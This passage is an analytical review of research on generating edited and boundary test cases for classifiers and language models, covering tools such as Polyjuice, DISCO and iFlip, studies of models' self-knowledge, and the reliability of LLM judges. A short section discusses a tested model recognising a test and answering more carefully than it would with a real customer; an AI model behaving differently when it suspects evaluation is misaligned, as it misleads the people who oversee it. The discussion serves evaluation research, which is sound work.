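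When the researchers used more types of edit but the same number of examples, accuracy on other kinds of text rose. This supports the view that earlier collections covered too few features. But collecting more edits of the same sort didn't solve the problem. The inference edits helped only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and ordinary data did better beyond that. A stronger pretrained model also benefited less. With BERT, the edited data scored 60.2% and ordinary data 59.7%, while with RoBERTa the edited data scored 70.0% and ordinary data 73.8%.

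Edits help most when an owner has very few examples, which is usually the case with a new concept. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024) describes a study of this situation that treated each participant's own final labels as correct. When participants hadn't labelled any suitable real text, edited examples let the model start learning.

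The pairs are still just as useful as tests, as Huang and colleagues say. A training set has to cover most of what matters, or it can teach the model to ignore the rest, but a single pair with correct labels is enough to prove in a test that the target is wrong.

### Letting a model write the edits

If people's edits are too alike, a generator might supply more variety. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences to produce edited versions of a sentence. The user can choose one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, deletion or a change of quantity, and mark where it should go. Polyjuice can turn "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Wu and colleagues note that a person asked to edit the sentence might think of the first version and miss the second.

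Polyjuice doesn't label its edits, so people still have to. Labelling takes about 70% less effort than writing edits from scratch, but much of the output is no use for a contrast set because people gave between 40% and 63% of the edits, depending on the task, the same label as the original. The remaining edits made tests about as hard as those written by experts. On film reviews, the best available model scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.9% on the edits, almost exactly the drop that Gardner and colleagues had found.

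The edits were less dependable as training data. A pilot study suggested that, for inference and duplicate questions, random edits were no better than the same number of ordinary examples. Wu and colleagues got improvements by targeting particular patterns, such as by having Polyjuice replace "beneath" in "His surfboard is beneath him". A person first had to suspect that prepositions were a weak point, much as an AdaTest user has to suspect that a topic is one.

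Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, removed the human labeller as well. Their system edits the first sentence of an inference pair to produce a chosen label:

1. A program splits the sentence into phrases and blanks out one at a time.
2. GPT-3 fills each blank in a way that should give the new label, which produces far more edits than the system needs.
3. Simple filters discard edits that copy the prompt or take a shortcut, such as adding "not".
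4. A teacher, which is another model trained for inference, estimates the probability of the new label before and after the edit. The system keeps edits that raise it by a large margin.

Crowd workers then labelled a random sample without seeing the originals. The edits had the intended label 83.1% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues' project. With a sample of 510, that difference is a tie, though Chen and colleagues describe it as exceeding human quality. The edits were much more varied than the human ones, scoring 0.23 against 0.79 on a measure of how much the texts repeat one another. GPT-3 was worse at turning other labels into contradictions. It often changed the subject instead, which left the two sentences unrelated.

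Models trained with DISCO's edits scored an average of 6 percentage points higher on a range of difficult inference tests. This fits Joshi and He's explanation, since the edits were more varied. But crowdworkers judged about one label in six to be wrong, so when the edits are used for testing, a target that fails a case may have answered correctly.

In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) made larger edits to reviews and found that in some settings the edited reviews were better training data than human-edited ones. But larger edits make worse tests, because if ten words have changed, a tester can't tell which one the target failed to respond to.

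More recent systems let the generator revise a failed edit. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), the generator, a language model, edits a text and the target labels the result. If the label doesn't change as intended, the generator receives feedback and revises the edit, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the target's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the target, or the generator's written criticism of its own edit. The loop stops at the first success because further revisions sometimes undo it.

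The table shows how often edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction. "One try" is a simple request for a minimal edit, and "loop" is iFlip with written criticism.

| Text to edit | Qwen3-32B, one try | Qwen3-32B, loop | Llama 3.3 70B, one try | Llama 3.3 70B, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review | 68.4% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News article (four topics) | 16.4% | 73.2% | 41.6% | 90.0% |
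| First sentence of an inference pair | 45.4% | 59.6% | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| Second sentence of an inference pair | 52.4% | 75.4% | 53.4% | 68.0% |

Feedback from the target clearly helps, but part of the gain on news articles came from larger edits. With Llama, the similarity between the original and edited articles fell from 0.71 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means the same.

These percentages measure only whether the target's label changes. If a generator adds a mention of a sponsor to a sports article and BERT's label changes from sport to business, iFlip counts a success even if every reader would still call it a sports article. Like Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, the loop finds the target's boundary, which may not match the owner's.

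### Can a model predict its own boundary?

A tester could ask the target model what would have changed its answer. An accurate explanation would describe the boundary directly, so the tester might be able to avoid the loop. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested how accurate such explanations are in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

Ordinary text has too many possible edits for anyone to identify the smallest one that works. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three prediction tasks with so few possible inputs that they could test them all:

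- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given their age and education (1,920 combinations);
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations);
- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

They wrote each combination as a short description and asked the model for a prediction. The full set of answers shows exactly where the model's boundary lies, whether or not its predictions are true of real people and houses. Next, they asked the model to revise each description so that its prediction would flip. They could then look up the prediction the model had already made for the revised description in a separate conversation.

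An edit is valid, in Mayne and colleagues' terms, if it flips the model's prediction. (This has nothing to do with whether a test case is valid in the sense of making sense and having a label the owner would accept.) To measure how large an edit is, they used Gower's distance, the average change across the features as a share of each feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ,

where p is the number of features and the sum covers all of them. The excess distance of a valid edit z′ is

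d(z, z′) − d(z, z*),

where z* is the nearest input that would have flipped the prediction. An edit with an excess distance of 0 changes no more than it needs to.

Suppose a model predicts that a 35-year-old with an associate's degree earns less than $50,000, and the smallest change that would flip its answer is raising the education to a bachelor's degree. Education has 24 levels and this is one step up, so the distance is ½ × 1/23 ≈ 0.02. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a doctorate, the age changes by 10 years out of a possible 79 and the education by four steps. The distance is then ½ × (10/79 + 4/23) ≈ 0.15, so the excess over the smallest change is about 0.13.

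The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one kind of request, they asked only for a revision that would flip the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained how to calculate the distance, and told the model to land just across its own boundary. The table shows averages of the seven models' individual results.

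| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance of valid edits | Exactly the nearest flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any edit | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest edit | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House price | any edit | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House price | smallest edit | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | any edit | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest edit | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

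When the models weren't asked to keep their edits small, the edits nearly always flipped their answer but changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to make a house expensive, 46% of the time it gave every feature its largest possible value: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. The new prediction is unsurprising and doesn't show where the boundary for an expensive house lies. On average across the three tasks, the models found the smallest edit that would flip their answer in 2.9% of cases.

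When asked for the smallest edit that would change their prediction, the models usually changed too little and the prediction stayed the same. They found the nearest flip in 14.9% of cases, about half of the cases in which they flipped the answer at all. Mayne and colleagues attribute the successes to inputs that were already close to the boundary, where a small edit was enough. No model did well on both measures, and the more capable ones had no clear advantage.

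The researchers looked for simpler explanations. Twenty versions of each request gave similar results with Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that the result wasn't an accident of wording. To check whether the boundary itself was unstable, they reworded the income question 50 times, and 91.4% of Llama's failed edits failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic can't explain all the failures either, since o3 correctly picked the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials.

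A more likely cause is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning. The reasoning compared distances correctly, but it treated the decision as one some outside system would make and never predicted the model's own answer. Instructing the model to imagine seeing the revised description afresh raised the share of valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the valid edits became slightly larger. This weakness is plausible because ordinary training doesn't reward a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation.

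The study is convincing about these models because the correct answer is known for every edit. But all seven date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may guess better. The tasks are also simpler than judging comments or refunds. Models probably do worse on text, where there are many more ways to miss the boundary, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't test whether one model can predict another's boundary. Still, if models can't reliably locate their own boundaries, a tester has little reason to trust a generator to locate another model's.

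### From a guess to a boundary

The models in Mayne and colleagues' study got one attempt and were not shown the result. A tester with access to the target model can run a proposed edit through it in seconds, see whether the label changes, and try another edit if it doesn't. The tester therefore has no reason to rely on the generator's claim that an edit works.

The two kinds of failure are useful together because the boundary lies between an edit that is too small and one that is too large, so the tester can narrow down its location by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Suppose a model predicts that a house of 2,000 square feet costs less than $1.5 million, and that one of 10,000 square feet with the same rooms costs more. If floor area changes in steps of 500 square feet, the houses are 16 steps apart. The tester starts with 6,000 square feet and, after four predictions, has two houses 500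 square feet apart that receive different answers.

Text has no midpoint, but a large edit usually consists of several smaller ones that the tester can apply one by one. In this example, with invented scores, the tester starts from "I enjoyed the talk at the church", which the toxicity classifier scores 0.03:

- The small edit "I hated the talk at the church" scores 0.12, so the label doesn't change.
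- The large edit "I hated the stupid talk at the mosque" scores 0.81, so it does.
- The large edit differs from the small one by the words "stupid" and "mosque". With only "stupid" added, "I hated the stupid talk at the church" scores 0.34.

The label must therefore change when "church" becomes "mosque". The two sentences differ by only one word, and the owner allows criticism of a talk in either building, so the owner can see that the target is wrong. In a further run, "I enjoyed the talk at the mosque" scores only 0.20, so the word "mosque" matters only in combination with hostile language.

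Halving takes about log₂ n runs for an edit made of n changes, so 16 changes take four runs. The survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) describes a related method called MiCE, which hides part of a text and has a language model fill the gap to suit the opposite label. MiCE uses the same kind of halving to decide how much to hide.

This procedure finds a place where the label changes, but a different edit might cross the boundary sooner, and applying the changes in a different order may lead to a different place. Each halfway sentence also has to make sense, and combining changes can produce nonsense, as averaging a 5 and a 7 did for Baum and Lang. If the target answers partly at random, the tester has to run each version several times.

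The more serious limit is that halving works only if the target's label changes at some point, and with the spoons comment it never does. A loop like iFlip's would treat "Count the spoons when the Catholics leave" as a failed attempt to make the comment toxic, discard that useful edit, and keep revising until it reached something like "vermin". When a generator writes an edit that should change the label and the target's label stays the same, either the edit is poor or the target has mislabeled it. Running the edit on the target again can't settle which, so the tester should save these edits and show them to the owner.

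## Are generated boundary cases valid and correctly labelled?

Many of them aren't, and the faulty ones can look just like discoveries. When the target's label differs from the one the generator expected, either the target or the test case may be at fault. A case can go wrong in three ways, illustrated here with requests to the shop that refunds unused items returned within 30 days:

- It can lie outside the concept. "What time do you open on Sunday?" isn't a refund request, so the target's answer shows nothing about how it decides refunds.
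- It can be confused or unrealistic. "I'm returning this unused kettle because it makes my tea taste of metal" describes a kettle that the customer both has and hasn't used, so neither decision is right.
- It can have a label that the owner would reject. The generator might think that "within 30 days" excludes day 30, and expect the shop to refuse a refund that the owner would approve.

Any careful reader can catch the question about Sunday and the contradictory kettle. To catch the wrong label, the reader has to know where the owner sets the boundary. Wrong labels are also much more common near a boundary than elsewhere. Suppose returns are spread evenly over 60 days and the generator applies a limit of 29 days. It will mislabel one return in 60. But if a tester asks it for one case each on days 29, 30 and 31, it will mislabel one in three.

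### How a bad case becomes a discovery

When there are only two labels, a mislabelled case looks like an error by the target whenever the target is right. Let w be the share of cases that the generator mislabels and e the share that the target gets wrong. If these mistakes are independent, the share of apparent errors that are really wrong labels is

w(1 − e) / [w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e].

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 cases and mislabels 10% of them, and the target model gets 5% wrong. The tester will see 140 apparent errors, of which 95 are wrong labels and 45 are real errors by the target. If a better target gets 1% wrong, 99 of the 108 apparent errors will be wrong labels. So a generator that is good enough for testing a weak target can be nearly useless for testing a strong one.

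Invalid inputs can cause the same problem. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a programming exercise whose input numbers must correspond to a set of whole-number lengths. The automatic input check didn't test for this, so it accepted generated inputs for which no such lengths exist. The resulting tests rejected correct programs.

### The Counterexample Game

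Philosophers have long tested definitions by looking for cases that the definitions misclassify. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do this for 20 concepts, including "game", "neighbour" and "to lie". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short first definition of each. One copy of a model then tested the definition by describing a case it would misclassify, another copy revised the definition to handle that case, and the process repeated.

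In one set of runs, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, did both jobs for ten rounds, six times per concept. It also served as the LLM judge, grading cases in place of a person. To check its verdicts, both authors and three philosophy graduate students rated 60 of its earlier counterexamples without knowing which round each came from. A counterexample was valid if the case was clear and realistic and the definition wrongly included or excluded it.

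One definition was "A game is an activity done for fun", and the counterexample was a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing. All five people and Opus accepted the counterexample, because poker is still a game.

Another counterexample to a definition of "game" described children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it, arguing that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all treat such play as a game. Four of the five people said it isn't one, and the fifth said only that it plausibly is. An owner who agreed with the four would have received a wrong label and a confident argument for it.

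On average, the human raters accepted 32% of the 60 cases, while Opus accepted 60%. Comparing each person's rating with Opus's verdict gives 300 pairs. Drucker and Mahowald report how many disagreements went each way, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 84 | 12 | 96 |
| Person rejected | 96 | 108 | 204 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

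Opus is a disappointing filter. Keeping only the cases Opus accepted would raise the share that a person also accepts from 32% to just 47%. Its rejections are much more reliable, since people agreed with 90% of them.

Some of this disagreement is due to the human raters, because any two of them agreed on only 57% to 78% of the cases. All five had academic training in philosophy or linguistics, so they may have been stricter than most readers. But we wouldn't expect 96 disagreements in one direction and 12 in the other if Opus differed from the raters only in the way they differed from each other.

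Valid counterexamples also became rarer as the game went on. Opus rated 69% of the first counterexamples valid, 42% to 50% of the second and third, and 17% to 30% of the sixth to tenth. Because Opus is a lenient rater, Drucker and Mahowald treat these figures as upper limits. Showing the model all the earlier rounds didn't help.

In longer games, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but Opus's ratings of their accuracy levelled off after the second round. One likely reason is that an invalid counterexample prompts a change the definition didn't need. A moderation policy could grow in the same way if a generator finds the problem cases and drafts the changes without anyone checking the cases in between.

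These rates probably overstate the problem for someone testing a classifier. Some counterexamples were invalid only because the definition already handled them. For example, one definition required neighbours to live in "close proximity", and the model's counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The raters replied that two miles can count as close in the country. A tester can run such a case through the classifier and see what label it gets. This doesn't help with the make-believe case, though, because the dispute there is about the right label.

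The rates also depend heavily on the concept. Opus judged 55% of the counterexamples for "neighbour" valid, but only 12% for "mistake", so a tester can't assume that a generator will do as well on one concept as it did on another.

### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to rely on screening generators by asking them to explain the owner's concept. It argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so someone who can define a haiku can probably recognise one too. A model may misunderstand concepts in other ways, so it could explain the owner's concept correctly and still misapply it.

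An interpretation f of a concept labels each relevant text 1 for a valid use of the concept or 0 for an invalid one. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions for which only people whose interpretation is f* answer every question correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation differs from f*.

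Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept by asking it to classify examples, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

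| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The rates in the first column aren't all on the same scale. The researchers doubled the error rate for classification, where guessing "yes" or "no" is wrong half the time, so that 1 would mean no better than guessing. They left the rates for writing and editing unchanged because those tasks have no such guessing rate. The models were therefore worse at writing and editing, which are the tasks a generator performs, than at classifying, even though the reported rate is higher for classification.

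A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticises the doubling as a way to make the numbers look bigger. It halves all three rates, although only the classification rate was scaled, according to the paper it criticises. Its stronger objection is the lack of a human comparison group. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so the study doesn't show that these failures are specific to machines. The missing comparison is a serious problem for the theory of keystones, but it matters less to a tester, who needs to know how often a generator's examples are wrong.

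The researchers also devised a test of incoherence that needs no human labels. A model writes either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then classifies the text in a separate conversation. The incoherence score is twice the share of texts whose classification doesn't match what the model was meant to write. GPT-4o scored 0.64, a mismatch rate of 32%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.03.

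But o3-mini did much worse on another automatic test. Each model wrote new questions related to one it had already answered correctly, gave right or deliberately wrong answers to them, and then graded those answers. In 33% of cases, o3-mini graded an answer it had meant to be right as wrong, or the reverse. The average across models was 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can approve a wrong answer it believed was right. However, some mismatches could be slips in working out an answer and have little to do with the concept.

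All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. The closest thing to a replication with newer ones comes from the same first author. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judge their own output on 491 concepts. They correct for guessing with the formula

(C − p) / (1 − p),

where C is how often the model agrees with itself and p is how often it would do so by chance. A score of 1 now means perfect agreement. The average was 0.89 when models had written valid examples and 0.67 when they had written invalid ones. If p is a half, the models agreed with themselves about 94% and 84% of the time.

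The lower figure is more worrying for boundary testing, which needs cases on both sides of the boundary. Scores on invalid examples also varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.91, while Mistral Large scored −0.44, meaning its judgments matched its own labels only 28% of the time.

A generator can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, across ten models, the more consistent ones repeated more medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on medical exam questions. With so few models, the pattern is suggestive at best, and it disappeared when the researchers compared concepts within a single model. Still, we would expect it, since a generator with a settled misconception will approve its own wrong labels every time.

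### Which mistakes do LLM judges make?

If a generator can't reliably check its own cases, another model might be able to, but it may also miss many invalid ones. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Most judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

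Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more of the invalid feedback than any other judge, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Opus 4.5 performed similarly in the Counterexample Game, rejecting 53% of what people rejected and accepting 88% of what they accepted.

Other judges are too strict. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models on definitions from an international standard and on versions that a program had falsified by removing a phrase or swapping words. Most of the models were good at spotting the false definitions but also rejected many of the true ones, sometimes for invented reasons. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which often noticed that something was wrong but accepted the definition anyway. A tester therefore can't apply the same correction to every LLM judge, because the direction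 of the bias depends on the model and the task.

Model judges disagree with people most on cases that also divide people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three people label the same political texts under the same instructions. They compared each model with one person at a time and counted a text as clear if the other two people agreed on its label. In the seven studies where people agreed relatively well, the models matched the person on about 89% of the clear texts but only 66% of those on which the other two disagreed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in court opinions, where models were less certain about questions on which people disagreed.

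Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a model and a person disagree, the cause is often an unclear text or rule, not necessarily a mistake by the model. This is plausible for political texts, but it doesn't explain every case. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that judges made errors on ambiguous requests even though people agreed about them.

The study used 91 requests that call for more than a quick answer. In one, the user wants a customer email announcing when a dashboard will "go live", but the project timeline has separate dates for the end of testing, technical access and the public launch. A good assistant should ask which date the user means. Four models responded to all the requests, and LLM judges graded the responses. Three researchers then graded 50 of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts.

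| Type of request | Responses | Judge agreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Goals conflict | 18 | 88.9% |
| Affected groups disagree | 18 | 88.9% |
| Information is missing or ambiguous | 14 | 71.4% |
| All | 50 | 84.0% |

The three researchers agreed on all 14 ambiguous cases, so disagreement over the correct labels can't explain why the judges did worst on them. The judges tended to reward answers that added a caveat but still committed to one interpretation, where the researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification or hold back. The evidence is thin, because the judges got only four of the 14 cases wrong (71.4% correct), compared with two of 18 for each of the other types. If the pattern is real, a tester who asks humans to review only the cases people disagree on will miss some of the judges' mistakes.

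### Wrong answers in generated software tests

Programmers have the same problem with unit tests, which run one small part of a program on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected output. A language model that writes such a test has to supply both the input and the expected output. Software engineers call the difficulty of knowing the right output "the oracle problem".

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 tests for 895 Java functions. In 623 of those tests (4.4%), the expected output contradicted what the function did. The paper reports this as 15.6% because it counts them as a share of the 3,991 tests excluded for any reason, including failure to compile. A test with a wrong expected output can still run much of the code before it fails, so code coverage doesn't reveal the mistake.

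To count these errors, Shi and colleagues treated the existing code as correct. This makes sense for tests that check whether a later change alters the program's behaviour. But if the code has a bug, a test that expects the right answer will count as wrong, and one that expects the buggy answer will pass. Someone testing a classifier can't use this method, because they would have to assume the classifier is always right.

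Sometimes programmers have a trusted solution that can calculate the expected outputs. *Robust Code RL* used one, but it didn't help with the impossible inputs, which had no correct output.

The program that checks an answer can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026), a study of checkers for AI agents, describes a task in which the agent was allowed to look up a customer's past disputes. The generated checker omitted this from its list of permitted actions, so it would reject an agent that did it. One of the study's safeguards is to run an existing checker on every constructed case and compare its verdict with the intended label. A mismatch shows that either the label or the checker is wrong, and someone has to find out which.

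### Does the target notice that it is being tested?

Even a valid, correctly labelled case can give a misleading result if the target treats it differently from a real one. A general-purpose language model might infer from stilted wording or an unusually neat dilemma that the request is a test, and answer more carefully than it would for a customer. A small classifier can't recognise a test, but if it was trained on hurried, misspelt comments, it may still respond differently to a generator's tidy prose.

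Realistic wording should help, and Bao and colleagues screened their requests for it. But the target may still respond differently to a case that looks real to a person than to a real request. A tester can check this by having the generator rewrite real requests in its own style without changing any facts. If the target's decisions change, its failures on generated cases may not carry over to real ones.

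### What do better checks cost?

The simplest check is to label every case again without showing the intended label, and keep only the cases where the two labels match. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a small decision-making model, used this kind of filter, which kept 82 of 100 cases in one category. The filter takes little effort because a model can do the second labelling. But it also removes valid cases that are hard to label, and it can't remove mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently.

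A tester can also make the checker deliberately strict. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the code that would score each test case, which specified exactly what the test measured. It caught 898 of 900 cases in which they had planted an error. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the researchers accepted that such a strict checker would also reject good cases. This is reasonable when new cases take almost no effort to generate, provided that the good cases it rejects aren't concentrated at the boundary.

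Using more judges helps only modestly. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback that at least four models called invalid raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Both methods need 14 judgements per case.

If a tester only wants to know how many cases are valid, a biased judge can still be useful. Let g be the true share of valid cases, v⁺ the share of valid cases that the judge accepts, and v⁻ the share of invalid cases that it rejects. The share that it accepts overall is

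P = g v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻),

which we can solve for g:

g = (P + v⁻ − 1) / (v⁺ + v⁻ − 1).

If a judge accepts 96% of valid cases but rejects only 25% of invalid ones, and it accepts 90% of all the cases, the estimated share of valid cases is only about 71%. This estimate is unreliable because one extra percentage point in the judge's acceptance rate raises it by almost five. Jain and colleagues used a more elaborate version that combined all 14 judges with human labels for five of the models that wrote feedback. Their estimates were within 1.2 percentage points of the true shares. But people had spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from those five models, and the method doesn't show which cases are bad. It also assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every generator's output, which may not be true if one generator writes more borderline cases than another.

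Generators can also produce fewer bad cases by staying closer to typical ones. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) did this with images, including handwritten digits like those Baum and Lang had trouble with. The share of boundary pairs that people accepted peaked at 80% when the generator stayed moderately close to the average image. But a generator that stays close to the average produces less variety and will miss unusual cases.

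Human review remains the best check, but it can be less reliable when reviewers see the model's label. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of public comments on proposed US regulations, had a person check a sample of its LLM-written labels. The reviewer upheld 97 of the 102 labels they could decide on, and the five they rejected were all borderline. But the reviewer could see the model's labels while judging, and people tend to accept suggestions that look reasonable. Shang and colleagues avoided this problem by using blind review.

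The owner doesn't have to review every case. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the wrong labels are concentrated among the 140 apparent errors. At half a minute each, the owner can label these in 70 minutes, which removes the 95 false discoveries and leaves the 45 real ones. The tester should hide the expected labels and mix in some cases that the target passed, so that the owner can't guess the verdict from being asked about a case. If 140 is too many, Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest starting with the cases on which several models disagree, since people are most likely to disagree on those too.

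This procedure misses cases that the generator and the target both label wrongly, because they look like passes. If the two models' mistakes are independent, there will be about five such cases among the 1,000. There could be many more if both models learned the same misconception.

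## What if the owner is unsure where the boundary lies?

If the owner is unsure where the boundary lies, some cases have no right label until the owner decides on one. The formal definition of a concept assumes the owner has a label f(x) for every input in its range, but real owners often decide as they go.

The shop refunds unused items returned within 30 days. A customer returns a kettle on day 12 after plugging it in once to see whether the light came on. The shop's model refuses the refund, but the manager would have granted it. The meaning of this disagreement depends on how the manager reached that view.

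| The owner's position | In the shop | What the divergence means |
|---|---|---|
| Has a view but hasn't stated it | Staff have always refunded items that customers only switched on | The target is wrong, probably because nobody told it |
| Forms a view on seeing the case | Nobody had thought about switching on | The target had no right label to miss, and the shop now has a new rule |
| Changes an earlier view | The manager used to count switching on as use | The target may be applying the old rule correctly |
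| Several owners disagree | The manager would pay, but the finance director wouldn't | Any decision differs from somebody's |

A test report would record the same failure each time, but the target has made a plain error only if the manager already held the view and hadn't stated it. Asking the manager may not settle whether they did, because people easily believe they have always held a view they formed a minute ago.

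### Cups, bowls and tomatoes

In the 1970s, the linguist William Labov studied the boundaries of everyday words by showing people drawings of containers and asking them to name them. According to *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021), people agreed about typical cups and bowls but not about the shapes in between, such as one too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup. In another experiment, participants who repeated a sorting task after a few weeks were highly inconsistent with their own earlier answers about borderline items, such as whether a tomato is a fruit.

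Context moved Labov's boundary too. People were more likely to call a drawing a bowl if they imagined it full of mashed potatoes than if they imagined coffee. His definition of "cup" allows for this. People regularly use the word for a round container if the ratio of its depth to its width is within r_b of 1, where

r_b = α₁ + α₂ + …

adds an allowance for each typical feature the container has, such as a handle. Beyond that limit, they use the word only some of the time, and less often as the shape gets more extreme.

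Suppose a handle and coffee each add 0.3 to the allowance, which is how far a container's depth-to-width ratio can be from 1 while people still reliably call it a cup. A container half as deep as it is wide has a ratio of 0.5, which is 0.5 away from 1. If it has a handle and holds coffee, the allowance is 0.6, so people should reliably call it a cup. If it has a handle but holds potatoes, the allowance is only 0.3, so some people won't.

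A tester can handle context by including it in the case. If a comment's label depends on what it replies to, the owner and the target should both see the earlier comment. Added context won't produce agreement about shapes that are simply in between. But an owner, unlike Labov's participants, can decide the answer, as the US Supreme Court did in 1893 when it ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for the purpose of import duties, regardless of how botanists classify them.

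### Did CoDev's users find the boundary?

The four people in Khani and Ribeiro's pilot were a computer scientist and three people with no background in AI. Each chose a concept and worked on it for five to seven rounds, and all four ended up with cases they couldn't label. The table shows how the sentences changed for two of the concepts.

| Concept | A starting example | An early suggestion | A late suggestion |
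|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and Islam | "Marco goes to the mosque" (neutral) | "Alice wants to convert everyone to Islam" | "Alice prays for ISIS" |
| Toxicity and gender | "men are superior to women" (toxic) | "women like to use emotion to manipulate" | "Men have caused most of the wars" |

For sentiment and Islam, the target's labels matched the user's on all the starting examples, so no problem appeared until CoDev generated more. Over the rounds, the users corrected clear mistakes, and the remaining disagreements were increasingly about sentences the users couldn't decide how to label. Khani and Ribeiro take this as a sign that the users had specified their concepts wherever the label was clear.

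The users' criteria may instead not cover the sentence. "Men have caused most of the wars" is hard to label because the user must decide whether a harsh generalisation about a group is acceptable when it is also a defensible claim about history. A single rule would settle that sentence and many others like it. Similarly, the sentiment of "Alice prays for ISIS" depends on whether "sentiment" means the writer's attitude or how unpleasant the event is. In both cases, the search seems to have found a gap in the instructions, and stopping there would leave a whole class of sentences without labels.

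CoDev's method could also produce this pattern before it had explored the rest of the boundary. The local model learns from the user's labels, so if the user labels a group of confusing sentences haphazardly, the local model will predict labels for similar sentences unreliably. It will then keep disagreeing with the target model on those sentences, and the search will keep returning to them.

To tell a missing criterion from a graded boundary, the user can write a rule for the disputed sentences, apply it to new ones, and label those again a few weeks later. If the labels stay the same, the user probably had lacked a rule, but if they keep changing, the concept itself may be graded at that point. The pilot did not include this follow-up, and its evidence that the target improved came from the users' own reports. The pilot does show that within a few rounds, people can reach cases they haven't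 decided.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed people's standards changing as they worked. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. The user chooses criteria, with suggestions from GPT-4, and marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several possible checks and selects the one that best matches the user's marks.

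Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 listed up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. It had instructions not to extract hashtags.

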